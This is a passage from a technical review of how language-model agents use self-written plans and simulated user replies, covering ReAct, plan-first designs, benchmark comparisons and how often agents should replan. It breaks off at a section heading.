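# Self-generated plans and simulated user replies in language-model agents

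## What plans and simulated replies are, and how an agent uses them

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, such as a web search or a message to its user, and reading the result before choosing the next. It also writes some text for its own later use, including plans and simulated replies. A plan lists the steps the agent is to take and is written before it takes them. A simulated reply is the model's guess at what the user would say next. Developers ask for plans mainly to keep long tasks in order, and for simulated replies to try out a message before a person sees it.

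Neither a plan nor a simulated reply gives the agent new outside information. The same model that would have chosen the action without them usually writes both, working from the same conversation. The way such a model generates text explains why writing them could still change what the agent does, and perhaps even improve it.

### From tokens to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule uses the scores to choose one token, which is added to the end of the sequence. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model repeats this process on the longer sequence until it produces a token that means "stop" or reaches a length limit. Raschka's *Autoregressive text generation* traces the word "autoregressive" to this reuse of earlier output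 as context for the next prediction. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token. At each step, the model uses the whole context through a mechanism called attention, which gives some earlier tokens more weight than others, as Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* explains.

A sentence the model has generated becomes part of its input, just as a sentence the user typed does. If the model has written that a shop closes at six, its next words depend on that claim, whether or not it is true.

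A language model only outputs text, so an agent needs a scaffold to turn that text into actions. The scaffold is the program and prompts around the model that determine what input it receives and what happens to its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user.

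One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each adds to the context. Once the context passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, so an early plan may remain only in condensed form. Codex also gives the model a built-in planning tool, and each call to it contains a written plan that is kept in the context like any other tool call.

### Role markers and private reasoning

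The model distinguishes the user's words from its own by role markers, special tokens that label a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. A chat template is the rule that turns a list of labelled messages into one sequence with these markers in place. Suppose a traveller writes to an airline's agent: "Move my Thursday evening flight to Friday morning, but don't spend more than €80." The model receives the airline's instructions between markers that open and close the system's turn, then the traveller's message between markers that open and close the user's turn, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn, with nothing after it. The model continues from there. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a chat is still only a sequence of tokens, and if a scaffold leaves out the assistant marker, the model may extend the traveller's message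 instead of answering it.

The same fact makes a simulated reply simple to produce. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) add the assistant's answer to the conversation, followed by the marker that opens a user's turn, and let the model continue. Another way is to keep the model in the assistant's role and instruct it to predict the user's response.

A marker records the role that the scaffold assigned to some text, which may not be its real author. Bolin notes that Codex inserts messages under the user's role that state the working directory and the type of command shell, although no user typed them. OpenAI's guide to the "harmony" format, which its gpt-oss models use, ranks user messages above assistant messages when instructions conflict. A simulated reply that stays in the context under the user's marker, or a fabricated user turn, therefore has more authority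 than the same words under the assistant's marker, and the agent may act on it as though the user had written it.

Many current models also write private reasoning before they answer. It can contain arithmetic, recalled facts, doubts and false starts, as well as a plan, which is the part that sets out future steps. In the harmony format, the model's reasoning goes into an "analysis" channel that users should not see, while a "commentary" channel carries most tool calls and occasionally a numbered action plan meant for the user. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the analysis text while the model is making tool calls and to drop it after a final answer, so a plan that exists only in that channel is no longer available to the model when the user writes again.

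Other scaffolds keep the plan on purpose. In *Learning When to Plan* by Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), the model can open its output with a plan between two tags. The program extracts the plan and keeps it as the current one until the model writes another. The action *a*ₜ at step *t* then depends on the context *c*ₜ and the plan *p*ₜ, written π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ, *p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is either a new plan or the previous one, *p*ₜ₋₁.

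A simulated reply, as the term is used here, is produced while the agent is dealing with a real user, and it can affect the message that this user gets. A user simulator is any model that plays the user, but developers often use one only to train or test an assistant. For example, the CollabLLM training recipe, which Shekkizhar and colleagues applied to a small model, rewards an assistant according to how sampled continuations of the conversation turn out. The finished assistant can then answer without simulating the user's reply.

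### One request, handled four ways

In the example of the traveller with the €80 limit, suppose the airline charges a €35 change fee on top of any difference in fare, and its search tool shows only the difference. On Friday morning there is a 7:10 flight for €60 more and an 11:40 flight for €40 more.

An agent that handles the request directly might search, see €60, change the ticket to the 7:10 and report success, but the traveller would pay €95. Working directly doesn't make this mistake inevitable, and a capable model may well look up the fee without writing anything about it.

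In a ReAct loop, the model alternates a short written thought, an action and the observed result. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formalises the thought as an extra kind of action. It expands the agent's choices from *A*, the set of actions that affect its environment, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A thought *â*ₜ gets no response from the environment and only lengthens the context, *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), on which the next choice depends. In the booking example, the model might write after the search that €60 is only the fare difference and that the ticket's rules may add a fee. It then looks up the rules, writes that the 7:10 comes to €95 and the 11:40 to €75, and books the 11:40.

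When an agent plans first, the model writes the steps before calling any tool: read the booking and the fare rules; search Friday morning flights; add the fee to each fare difference and discard totals above €80; change the ticket to the earliest flight left; report the price. An executor, often the same model, then turns the steps into actions. In the plan-and-execute design from *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025), each subtask gets its own ReAct-style run, optionally with the plan and summaries of the earlier subtasks in the prompt. Planning first puts the fee check in the plan before the model has seen any tempting price. But the agent also writes the plan when it has the least information, and this plan has no step for what to do if no Friday morning flight fits under €80.

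The agent uses a simulated reply later, after it has found the 11:40 and drafted a message offering it. Before the message is sent, the scaffold has the model generate the traveller's reply. In it, the traveller complains that the 11:40 lands too late for a noon meeting. The agent revises the message to offer the 11:40 at €75, mention that the 7:10 would cost €95, and ask which the traveller prefers. The model made up the noon meeting, and the real traveller may not have one. The revision still helps if travellers who move a flight to the morning tend to care when they arrive. If they don't, they only have one more sentence to read. If the simulated traveller had answered "yes, book it", the agent would still have needed the real traveller's permission to book.

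### Where the techniques came from

Yao and colleagues introduced the ReAct loop by giving PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples in which people had typed their thoughts alongside their actions. The tasks were question answering and fact checking with a small Wikipedia search tool, a text game set in a household, and a shopping site. Prompts with the thoughts did better than "act-only" prompts, which used the same examples with the thoughts deleted. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation. It attributes the success in tasks such as the household game to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test problems, rather than to the content of the thoughts or their interleaving with actions.

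*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish planning as a separate first stage. The standard prompt of the time asked a model to think step by step, and in a sample of 100 arithmetic problems, 12 answers were wrong because the model had skipped a step. Wang and colleagues replaced that prompt with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by a request to carry out the plan. They tested it with GPT-3 on ten sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The model was not yet acting as an agent, because it wrote the plan and the solution in a single output and used no tools, so it received no results partway through that could require a change of plan.

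Simulated replies date back to at least 2017. In *Deal or No Deal?*, published that year, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks on 5,808 negotiations in which pairs of people divided up books, hats and balls. Special tokens marked which turns the agent had written and which it had read, and the model learned to predict both speakers' words. It could therefore simulate possible endings of a negotiation before sending its next message, which they called dialogue rollouts. They also trained the model by having it negotiate with a fixed copy of itself as a simulated partner.

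### What the text could contribute

Writing a plan or simulated reply may help simply by adding computation. Each token the model writes gives it another pass through its network before it has to act, which could help even if the words were worthless. One test is to replace the words with filler. If the model does just as well, the content of the words was not what helped. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) set up such a test by replacing written reasoning with strings of dots, from none up to the length of the longest reasoning sampled for the question.

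Results with filler are mixed. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that models with suitable training can use dots to solve certain problems whose parts can be computed in parallel. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites experiments by Greenblatt in which some recent models benefited without such training. For example, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts. The paper's own experiments swapped the stored computations at the filler positions and found that they were specific to the question. But in *Think Fast* (2026), which covered a range of benchmarks, filler of any length had almost no overall effect. The exceptions included the Sally-Anne task, on which GPT-5.4 improved and Anthropic's Opus models got worse. Filler probably does help, but only on particular kinds of problem. These experiments tested answers to set problems,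 whereas a plan has to be useful many actions later. They are therefore a reason to include a filler condition in studies of planning, but they don't explain why plans help.

A plan may also serve as a record. By the fortieth tool result, the traveller's €80 limit is far back in the context, and the agent can more easily use a line in the plan that restates it. One test is to let the agent write its plan and take its first action, then delete the plan. If the plan helped through the computation done while writing it, the benefit should largely survive in that first action. If the agent was benefiting from consulting the record, the benefit should fade in later actions, and fade more in longer tasks. Repeating the traveller's request at intervals should then give much of the same benefit. *Think Fast* hints at this, since repeating the question modestly helped GPT-5.4 and the Opus models where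 filler did not, but its questions were too short for any information to be far back in the context.

Commitment is harder to separate from a record, because both need the text to stay in the context. A record supplies facts, whereas a commitment makes the agent more likely to take a course of action because the plan includes it, even where another would do as well. An experimenter can test for commitment by editing the plan without changing the facts in it, for example by replacing a comparison of flights by price with one by departure time, and checking whether the order of the tool calls changes to match. If the agent does the same thing regardless of the plan, the plan was at most a description of what the model would have done anyway. If the agent keeps to the edited plan after a tool result has made it foolish, the commitment is real and harmful.

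Finally, the text may be a guess that events can confirm or refute. A plan contains guesses about the world, such as that Friday morning has a seat under €80, and if the search finds none, the agent should replan. A simulated reply is entirely a guess, and it can be compared with the real traveller's answer. Accuracy alone would not show that the guess helped, however, because the agent also gets to redraft its message, and second drafts are often better. The control is to give the agent a simulated reply from another traveller's conversation and ask for the same revision. If the new message is just as good, the improvement came from redrafting and not from the content of the simulated reply.

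## Writing a plan before acting: designs and measured effects

A scaffold can use a plan in three main ways. It can keep the plan in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct loop, hand a finished plan to an executor, or split the task into subtasks and run each in its own context. These designs differ mainly in what the model can still read when it chooses an action.

### What each design keeps and what it discards

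The smallest change to a ReAct loop is to add a plan to its prompt. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a list of steps before its first action. After each action, the model rewrites all the remaining steps using the goal, the old plan and the full history of actions and results, a procedure called AdaPlan. If *p*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is step *i* of the plan after *t* actions, then *p*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = *p*ᵢ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ for every *i* ≤ *t*. In the earlier flight example, an agent that found no Friday morning seat within €80 could replace "change the ticket" with "ask the traveller".

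*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the plan to one short subgoal, such as "find and cool a cup". At every step, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the subgoal, then a single action. If it writes KEEP, it must copy the previous subgoal word for word. Its prompt contains the task, the current subgoal, the permitted actions and only the most recent observations and actions. Once older results have dropped out, the subgoal may be the only record of what the agent was trying to do. The ReAct prompt in the same experiments also shows recent observations and actions, but not the thoughts that led to them, so the model has to work out what it was trying to do again at each step.

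A finished plan can also go to an executor that does no planning. In the strictest version, the executor is an ordinary program that performs the listed actions in order. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) studies this version, which it calls offline planning. The model reads a prose description of the task and returns either a complete list of actions or a statement that the goal is unreachable. The executor receives only the list, without the model's reasoning, and results during execution cannot change the list.

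*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible executor, a GPT-4o agent that receives the plan one step at a time. The agent runs a ReAct loop until it has an answer for the current step, then gets the next one. It can work around a vaguely worded step, but it cannot change later steps.

When each subtask has its own context, the scaffold must select what information to pass between subtasks. Gupta and colleagues tested this design on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. The planner reads a short description of each app and must write subtasks that an executor can carry out independently, without phrases such as "the previous list". For a request to collect $13 on Venmo from a friend called Stacy, the plan has four subtasks: log in and save the access token in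 a named variable, find Stacy among the contacts and save her user ID, create the payment request, and mark the task complete.

The executor receives the plan, summaries of earlier subtasks, and an open Python session with its saved variables, but not the earlier thoughts, error messages or raw search results. Suppose the contacts include two people called Stacy. One run looks up Stacy, picks one of the two and saves her ID. The next run sends the payment request to that ID, with no record that there were two matches. Dropping the earlier material does keep each context short, which saves tokens and leaves room for worked examples.

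### The same model with and without a plan

The table below lists comparisons in which the model stays the same and only the scaffold or prompt changes. Peng and colleagues and Lu and colleagues use ReAct as the baseline. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ask the model directly for the list of actions in their baseline, and ask it to sketch subgoals before that list in their plan-first version. ALFWorld is the household text game from the original ReAct experiments.

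| Study and task | Model | Baseline | Plan first | Tokens and model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.3% | 2.9% | Equal limits, no count of tokens used |
| Same | Trained with PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% | Same |
| Same | Trained with GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% | Same |
| Same | Trained with GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% | Same |
| Lu and colleagues, average score on six benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 48.7 | Unequal: the model also revises the plan after every action |
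| Same | LLaMA3.1-8B | 41.7 | 47.3 | Same |
| Same | Qwen3-8B | 49.4 | 53.0 | Same |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, formal planning tasks | GPT-4o | 57.5% | 75.0% | Unequal: two calls instead of one, about twice the tokens |
| Same | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | Same |
| Same | GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 17.5% | Same |
| Same | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | Same |

In the HiPER experiments, the plan-first prompt lowered the untrained model's success rate. Both success rates, with and without the prompt, are so low that they may reflect formatting more than planning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had to produce three tagged blocks in a fixed order, and Peng and colleagues suggest that it could not follow the instructions well enough.

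The effect of the plan-first prompt changed under reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and an algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that earned a reward. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward, and favours choices that turn out better than predicted. GRPO has no critic and instead compares several attempts at the same task. GiGPO also compares individual steps taken from the same state. With the plan-first prompt, PPO gained 13.1 points and GiGPO 4.4, while GRPO lost 1.3. These are averages over three runs, and GRPO's baseline varied by ±8.2, so its small loss is not evidence that the prompt did harm. The GiGPO baseline comes from that algorithm's original paper rather than from a new run.

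The gains varied by type of task. PPO's success at finding an object and examining it under a lamp rose from 37.5% to 73.5%, although the baseline figure varied by ±21.7. GiGPO improved from 76.4% to 92.9% on tasks with two objects but fell from 94.4% to 81.0% on tasks that involve heating something. Explicit subgoals may help an agent keep several stages in order, but they did not help on every multi-stage task.

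The comparison changed more than planning, because the ReAct prompt asks for free reasoning before each action and the plan-first prompt does not. The experiment therefore compares a short subgoal that stays in the prompt with longer reasoning that is dropped after each step. Both versions allowed 512 tokens per response and 50 steps per task. The sample responses with subgoals are only a line or two long, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the gain. A better explanation is that the subgoal served as a record, since it was the only statement of intent carried over from one step to the next. A ReAct baseline that kept its earlier thoughts in the prompt would have tested this.

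HiPER also includes a training method designed for the plan-first format. It splits the model's output at each step into a decision to keep or switch, *q*ₜ, a subgoal, *o*ₜ, and an action, *a*ₜ. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, the algorithm has to work out which of these choices earned it. HiPER groups all the steps taken under one subgoal into a segment and treats the segment as a single large step. If segment *k* starts at step *b*ₖ and earns a total reward *R*ₖ, the basic signal for its subgoal is

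δₖ = *R*ₖ + γ^(*b*ₖ₊₁ − *b*ₖ) · *V*ʰⁱᵍʰ(at *b*ₖ₊₁) − *V*ʰⁱᵍʰ(at *b*ₖ).

Here *V*ʰⁱᵍʰ is the critic's estimate of future reward when the model is about to choose a new subgoal, and γ discounts later rewards. The signal is positive if the segment went better than the critic predicted. HiPER evaluates individual actions within each segment in a similar way. To evaluate the choice to switch, it compares the expected reward from choosing a new subgoal now with that from continuing the old one.

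HiPER scored 95.3% on ALFWorld with the small model, against 91.1% for GiGPO with the same prompt. The advantage depends on a small penalty each time the model keeps its subgoal, which discourages it from holding one subgoal for the entire task. Without the penalty, HiPER scored 76.6%, below PPO with the same prompt. Penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 gave scores from 90.9% to 95.3%, so the gain over GiGPO ranged from nothing to about four points. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Peng and colleagues report 97.4% against GiGPO's 90.8%, but that comparison changes both the prompt and the training method.

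Lu and colleagues claim that AdaPlan outperforms ReAct by 12.76% without any training. In absolute terms, the average score across the three models rose 5.6 points, from 44.0 to 49.7. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded each run on whether it completed the task and how efficiently, so a plan could raise the score by making runs more efficient, even if no more of them succeeded. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three built for reasoning, which suggests that explicit plans may add less to a model that already reasons at length.

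The same experiments included ReAct agents that received general plans from a separate planner called MPO. These agents averaged 56.4 with Qwen2.5-7B and 50.9 with LLaMA3.1-8B, higher than each model's average with its own AdaPlan plans. Qwen3-8B averaged 51.9 with MPO's plans and 53.0 with its own. Plan quality probably explains part of the two weaker planners' lower scores with their own plans.

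After training, PilotRL averaged 69.6, compared with 64.6 for reinforcement learning without plans. But PilotRL also received more feedback during training. In the first stage, DeepSeek-V3 supplied plans and scored how closely the model followed them. In the next stage, it graded the model's own plans. The version without plans received rewards only for correct formatting and the outcome. Some of the five-point difference may come from the extra feedback rather than from having a plan at run time.

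On AppWorld, Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-4o's plan-and-execute agent, which splits the task into separate contexts, did worse than its ReAct agent, even with more worked examples in the prompt. Earlier in the study, they ran both agents on 147 training tasks, with repeated attempts, to build a collection of examples. The ReAct agent solved 141 and the plan-and-execute agent 134. Neither comparison equalised tokens or calls. They attribute the shortfall to planning before any results are in, but the design also discards detail between subtasks, and the study does not separate these two possible causes.

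The formal planning tasks gave the opposite result. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also ran ReAct agents that had to look up the task through tools and perform one action at a time. GPT-4o solved 40.0% of the solvable tasks this way, compared with 57.5% when asked directly for the full list of actions. Across the four models, ReAct used an average of 25,600 tokens per task, compared with 1,500 for the direct request. In both versions, a single action that broke the rules failed the task.

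The ReAct agents could have matched the offline planner. Four queries at the start would have revealed everything in the written task description, and an agent could then have written a full plan and carried it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that such an agent does at least as well as the offline planner, provided the plan fits within its limit on tool calls. The ReAct agents instead chose actions one by one and checked the current state before only 6.4% of them.

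Based on the two studies, planning first may work better when the agent can get the information it needs at the start. In AppWorld, the agent has to call an app to learn what it returns, whereas in the formal tasks the rules and starting state are available immediately and nothing unexpected happens. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. A single experiment could test it by varying how much the planner knows. None of these experiments covers the plan modes or to-do lists of coding agents such as Codex, which can read only part of a large codebase at a time.

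### Examples in the prompt as a rival explanation

The 2024 objection that ReAct's gains came from examples resembling the test problems also applies to plan-first agents, which often receive example plans. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues repeat the objection in their 2026 review of earlier work. Their own ReAct agents had no examples and did poorly, which fits the objection. But they ran no version with examples, so their results cannot show how much examples would have helped.

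Gupta and colleagues provide more direct evidence, although they did not design their study as a reply. They ran GPT-4o in the same ReAct loop each time and changed only the example in its prompt. With no example, GPT-4o solved 35.1% of 168 AppWorld tasks. With one handwritten example, the same for every task, it solved 50.6%. The success rate was 58.9% when the example was a randomly chosen record of the agent's own successful work on another task, and 64.0% when the record came from the most similar task.

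Most of the benefit therefore came from having any real example. Choosing a similar example added about five points, or two under a different measure of similarity. Similarity had a larger effect on reliability, raising the share of tasks that the agent solved in repeated runs from 43.5% with a random example to 57.1% with the most similar one. Each example contained both thoughts and actions, so the experiment does not show which helped.

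These results support part of the 2024 objection. Changing the example moved the score by up to 29 points, more than any effect of planning in the table above. A comparison between a plan-first agent and a ReAct agent can mislead if one of them has better examples. Differences in examples are unlikely to explain plan-and-execute's poor result in the AppWorld comparison, because its planner had four example plans and its executor had room for more examples than the ReAct agent did.

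### Testing plans against formal rules

An agent can fail with a sound plan or succeed despite a bad one, so success rates are an indirect test of planning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues test the plans themselves. They specify each task in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation that defines when each action is allowed and what it changes. The model receives only a prose version. In one group of tasks, it has to assign traffic to servers without assigning any to a server that is already full.

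Formally, a task has a starting state *s*₀, a set of goal states *G* and a function γ, which gives the next state for every permitted action. A plan ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*_T⟩ is executable if *s*ₜ = γ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ) is defined at every step. It is valid if it is executable and ends in a goal state. A program can check both properties without another model's judgement.

The benchmark has 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. The table's plan-first results for this benchmark come from a version of Plan-and-Solve that asks for four to ten subgoals. It raised GPT-4o's success rate by 17.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 20, with little or no benefit for the other two models. With only 40 solvable tasks, a difference had to reach at least 25 points to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None was that large, so the gains may be real, but the study was too small to confirm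 them.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning is a useful control because it also gives the model more text to work with. Its success rates were 77.5% for GPT-4o, 62.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 22.5% for Flash-Lite. Plan-and-Solve was within 2.5 points of these rates for three of the models and ten points lower for GPT-4o-mini. Sketching subgoals therefore had no clear advantage in success rate over ordinary reasoning, though it used fewer tokens per task (about 2,900, compared with 4,300). Tree of Thoughts, which explores and scores several partial plans, used 32,300 tokens and still did worse than the direct request for three of the four models.

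The most common failure was an action that the rules did not permit, which appeared in 46% to 64% of plans for solvable tasks, depending on the prompting method. Writing a plan also rarely led a model to identify a goal as impossible. Models did so in only 22 of 240 attempts, and 13 of those 22 were on a single task in which no robot gripper could pick up a ball. All four models predate the current generation of reasoning models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them deliberately, because a model trained to reason at length already does some of what these prompts ask for.

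The latest revision of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) uses plans that eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 6 Sol, wrote between June and September 2026. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule at the first action. Gemma 4 26B, for example, began one plan by picking up a block that was not on the table, which the rules do not allow.

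Armony and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not keep track of the state as they plan. But the first action depends only on the starting state, which is in the prompt, so an error in that action must have another cause, such as misreading the starting position or misapplying a rule.

The 58.3% figure also combines very different models and leaves out 5,479 of the 16,000 attempts, which timed out, produced nothing or gave output that the program could not read as a plan. On tasks about scheduling satellite observations, 97% of the remaining plans from GPT 6 Sol were executable, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% for the small Qwen3-8B. But only 39% of GPT 6 Sol's plans reached the goal, the same share as for Claude Opus 4.8.

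The prompt affected executability and validity differently. On the satellite tasks, a prompt that had the models write out the state as they went made 96% of plans executable, but only 17% valid. A prompt that gave the task in formal notation with one example produced fewer executable plans (65%) but more valid ones (57%). Checking the first action would therefore catch many bad plans with little effort, but it would miss plans that follow every rule and never reach the goal.

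These tests hold plans to a stricter standard than many agents need. A formal plan must name every action exactly, whereas a step such as "search Friday morning flights" leaves the details to the executor. An executor that reads error messages may also recover from a bad first step. The results matter most when a program carries out the plan with no further decisions by the model.

### Plans that look good and plans that help

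Most tasks have no formal rules to check a plan against, so developers often ask people or other models to judge it. In PilotRL's training, for example, DeepSeek-V3 graded plans from 1 to 5 on correctness, ease of execution and format. Such grades are useful only if the highest-rated plans also work best.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether the plans people prefer are the ones that help them. They had language models write two plans for each of 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions, without revealing the answers, and checked the plans by hand. Then 126 people chose which plan they thought would help them more, and worked through a randomly assigned one with a calculator or a web search. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. A GPT-4o agent also followed the plans, and seven models judged them.

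A simple average of people's results could mistake the skill of the person for the quality of the plan. To separate them, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a skill θⱼ for each person and a difficulty βᵢ for each question with a given plan, and models the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ))),

where γᵢ measures how sharply the item separates skilled people from less skilled ones (it is unrelated to the γ in the earlier formulas). The full model rescales these quantities and also takes into account how long people needed for correct answers. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty was the more helpful.

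People's preferences, the models' judgements and the GPT-4o agent's own success with the plans were all poor predictors of which plan helped people more. Each identified the more helpful plan with an accuracy below 63%, where guessing would give 50%. People did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen, so differences in personal taste do not explain the low accuracy. People tended to prefer short plans or plans that reused words from the question, but neither feature predicted whether a plan would help.

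Both the people and the agent still did better with a plan than without one. But four different models had written these plans and the researchers had checked them, so the result is weak evidence of how well an agent does when it follows its own unchecked plan.

The weak link between the agent's success and people's success suggests that a plan's value depends partly on who carries it out. PilotRL's results are consistent with this. Models that learned to plan and act together averaged 69.6, while pairs of separately trained planners and executors averaged 65.7. Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by people and by the agent to follow unhelpful plans. These attempts often failed because correct steps were carried out badly.

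## How often an agent should plan or look ahead

The HiPER agent decides at every step whether to keep its subgoal, and the PilotRL agent rewrites its plan after every action. Neither design shows how often replanning is worthwhile. Replanning lets an agent use what it has just learned, but it takes tokens and time, and an agent that keeps changing its plan may never finish one. Looking ahead by simulating an action before taking it involves a similar trade-off.

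### When a new plan is worth its cost

Paglieri and colleagues divide each step of an agent's work into three parts. A decision policy, φ, chooses *d*ₜ, which is 1 if the agent writes a new plan and 0 if it keeps the old one. A planning policy, ψ, writes the plan, and an acting policy, π, chooses the action. All three are the same language model, and *d*ₜ is 1 when the model's output begins with a plan.

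They call the expected benefit of a new plan the planning advantage:

*A*_plan(*c*ₜ) = E[*V*(*c*ₜ, *p*ₜ) − *V*(*c*ₜ, *p*ₜ₋₁)].

Here *V* is the future reward the agent can expect if it acts with the given plan in its context. The expectation E averages over the plans the model might write, some of which will be bad. The cost is

*C*_plan = *C*_tokens + *C*_latency + *C*_noise.

The token penalty grows with the length of the plan. The latency penalty comes from the time the agent spends writing, and is close to zero in a game that pauses for the agent's turn. The last penalty, for instability, is *k*_noise · *f*_p · (1 − *Q*_p), where *f*_p is how often the agent plans and *Q*_p is the average quality of its plans. Frequent planning therefore adds little instability if the plans are good.

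Suppose, using invented numbers, that serving the traveller from the earlier example well is worth 100 points, and that the agent plans to book the 11:40 flight. A search confirms the seat and the price. The old plan is now worth 90 points and a new one would be worth 91 on average, so the planning advantage is 1. Writing a plan subtracts 1 point for tokens and 1 for waiting time. If *k*_noise is 20, the agent plans at a quarter of its steps and its average plan quality is 0.6, instability subtracts another 20 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 2 points. Replanning would therefore leave the agent 3 points worse off.

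Then the booking tool returns an error because the 11:40 has sold out. The old plan is now worth only 30 points, since the agent would have to improvise. A new plan has an 80% chance of being sensible and worth 75 points, and a 20% chance of being no better than the old one, so it is worth 66 points on average. That 36-point advantage outweighs the penalty for replanning, which is still 4 points, so the agent should replan. If it planned at every step, the instability penalty would rise to 8 points and the total penalty to 10. The advantage would still outweigh the penalty here, but not at most other steps.

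The agent never calculates any of these quantities, and the experiments do not measure the instability cost directly. The formula is mainly a way to organise the reasons why frequent planning might hurt. Latency matters more outside turn-based games. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes embodied agents, such as robots, whose replanning prompts accumulate observations, records of failures and messages from other agents. As these prompts grow, replanning becomes slower and its duration becomes harder to predict.

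### Planning at every step, every few steps or never

Paglieri and colleagues first varied the planning schedule without training the model. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write a plan every *k* steps, with *k* set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, or never to plan. They ran each schedule 100 times in each of two environments, Crafter and a graph-search task. Crafter is a Minecraft-inspired survival game in which the agent reads text descriptions of its surroundings, gathers materials, makes tools and fends off creatures. In the graph-search task, the agent moves between connected nodes to reach a target, but sees only the connections near its current position and sometimes runs into dead ends.

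An intermediate schedule did best in both environments. The table gives the Crafter results, along with those of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose training is discussed below.

| Model | When it plans | Average reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Same | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Same | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
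| Same | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Same | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Same | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step barely beat never planning, although it used about 70 times as many tokens. The agent that wrote the most text did not do best, so extra computation cannot be the whole reason plans help. Even the best schedule used roughly 20 times as many tokens as never planning, for a reward about 10% higher.

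Paglieri and colleagues looked for instability in the graph task by counting how often the agent returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most often. The agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, while those with intermediate schedules backtracked less and succeeded more. This fits the idea that constant replanning makes an agent change direction too often. But the backtracking could also be partly a side effect of failure, because an agent that has not found the target keeps moving and has more chances to backtrack.

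The best schedule also depended on the model. In Crafter, Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse the more it planned. In the graph task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with frequent plans than it did with no plans or with a plan every 16 steps, which usually meant a single plan at the start. It also did worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the plan tags with the tags it had learned to use for private reasoning. Gemini's best planning frequency in the graph task was close to zero, although Paglieri and colleagues describe an intermediate optimum as a consistent trend.

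Lu and colleagues found the opposite with their trained Llama-3.1-8B. In BabyAI, a set of instruction-following tasks in a grid world, the model did best when it updated its plan at every step. Updating every five steps lowered the success rate by 14.96%, and the agent needed 24.5 steps on average, compared with 18.2 when it updated every two steps. But the model's PilotRL training had it update its plan at every step, so it was not trained on the slower schedules. The result shows that frequent replanning can work for a model trained to do it, but is weaker evidence about which schedule is best in general.

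### Replanning when something has changed

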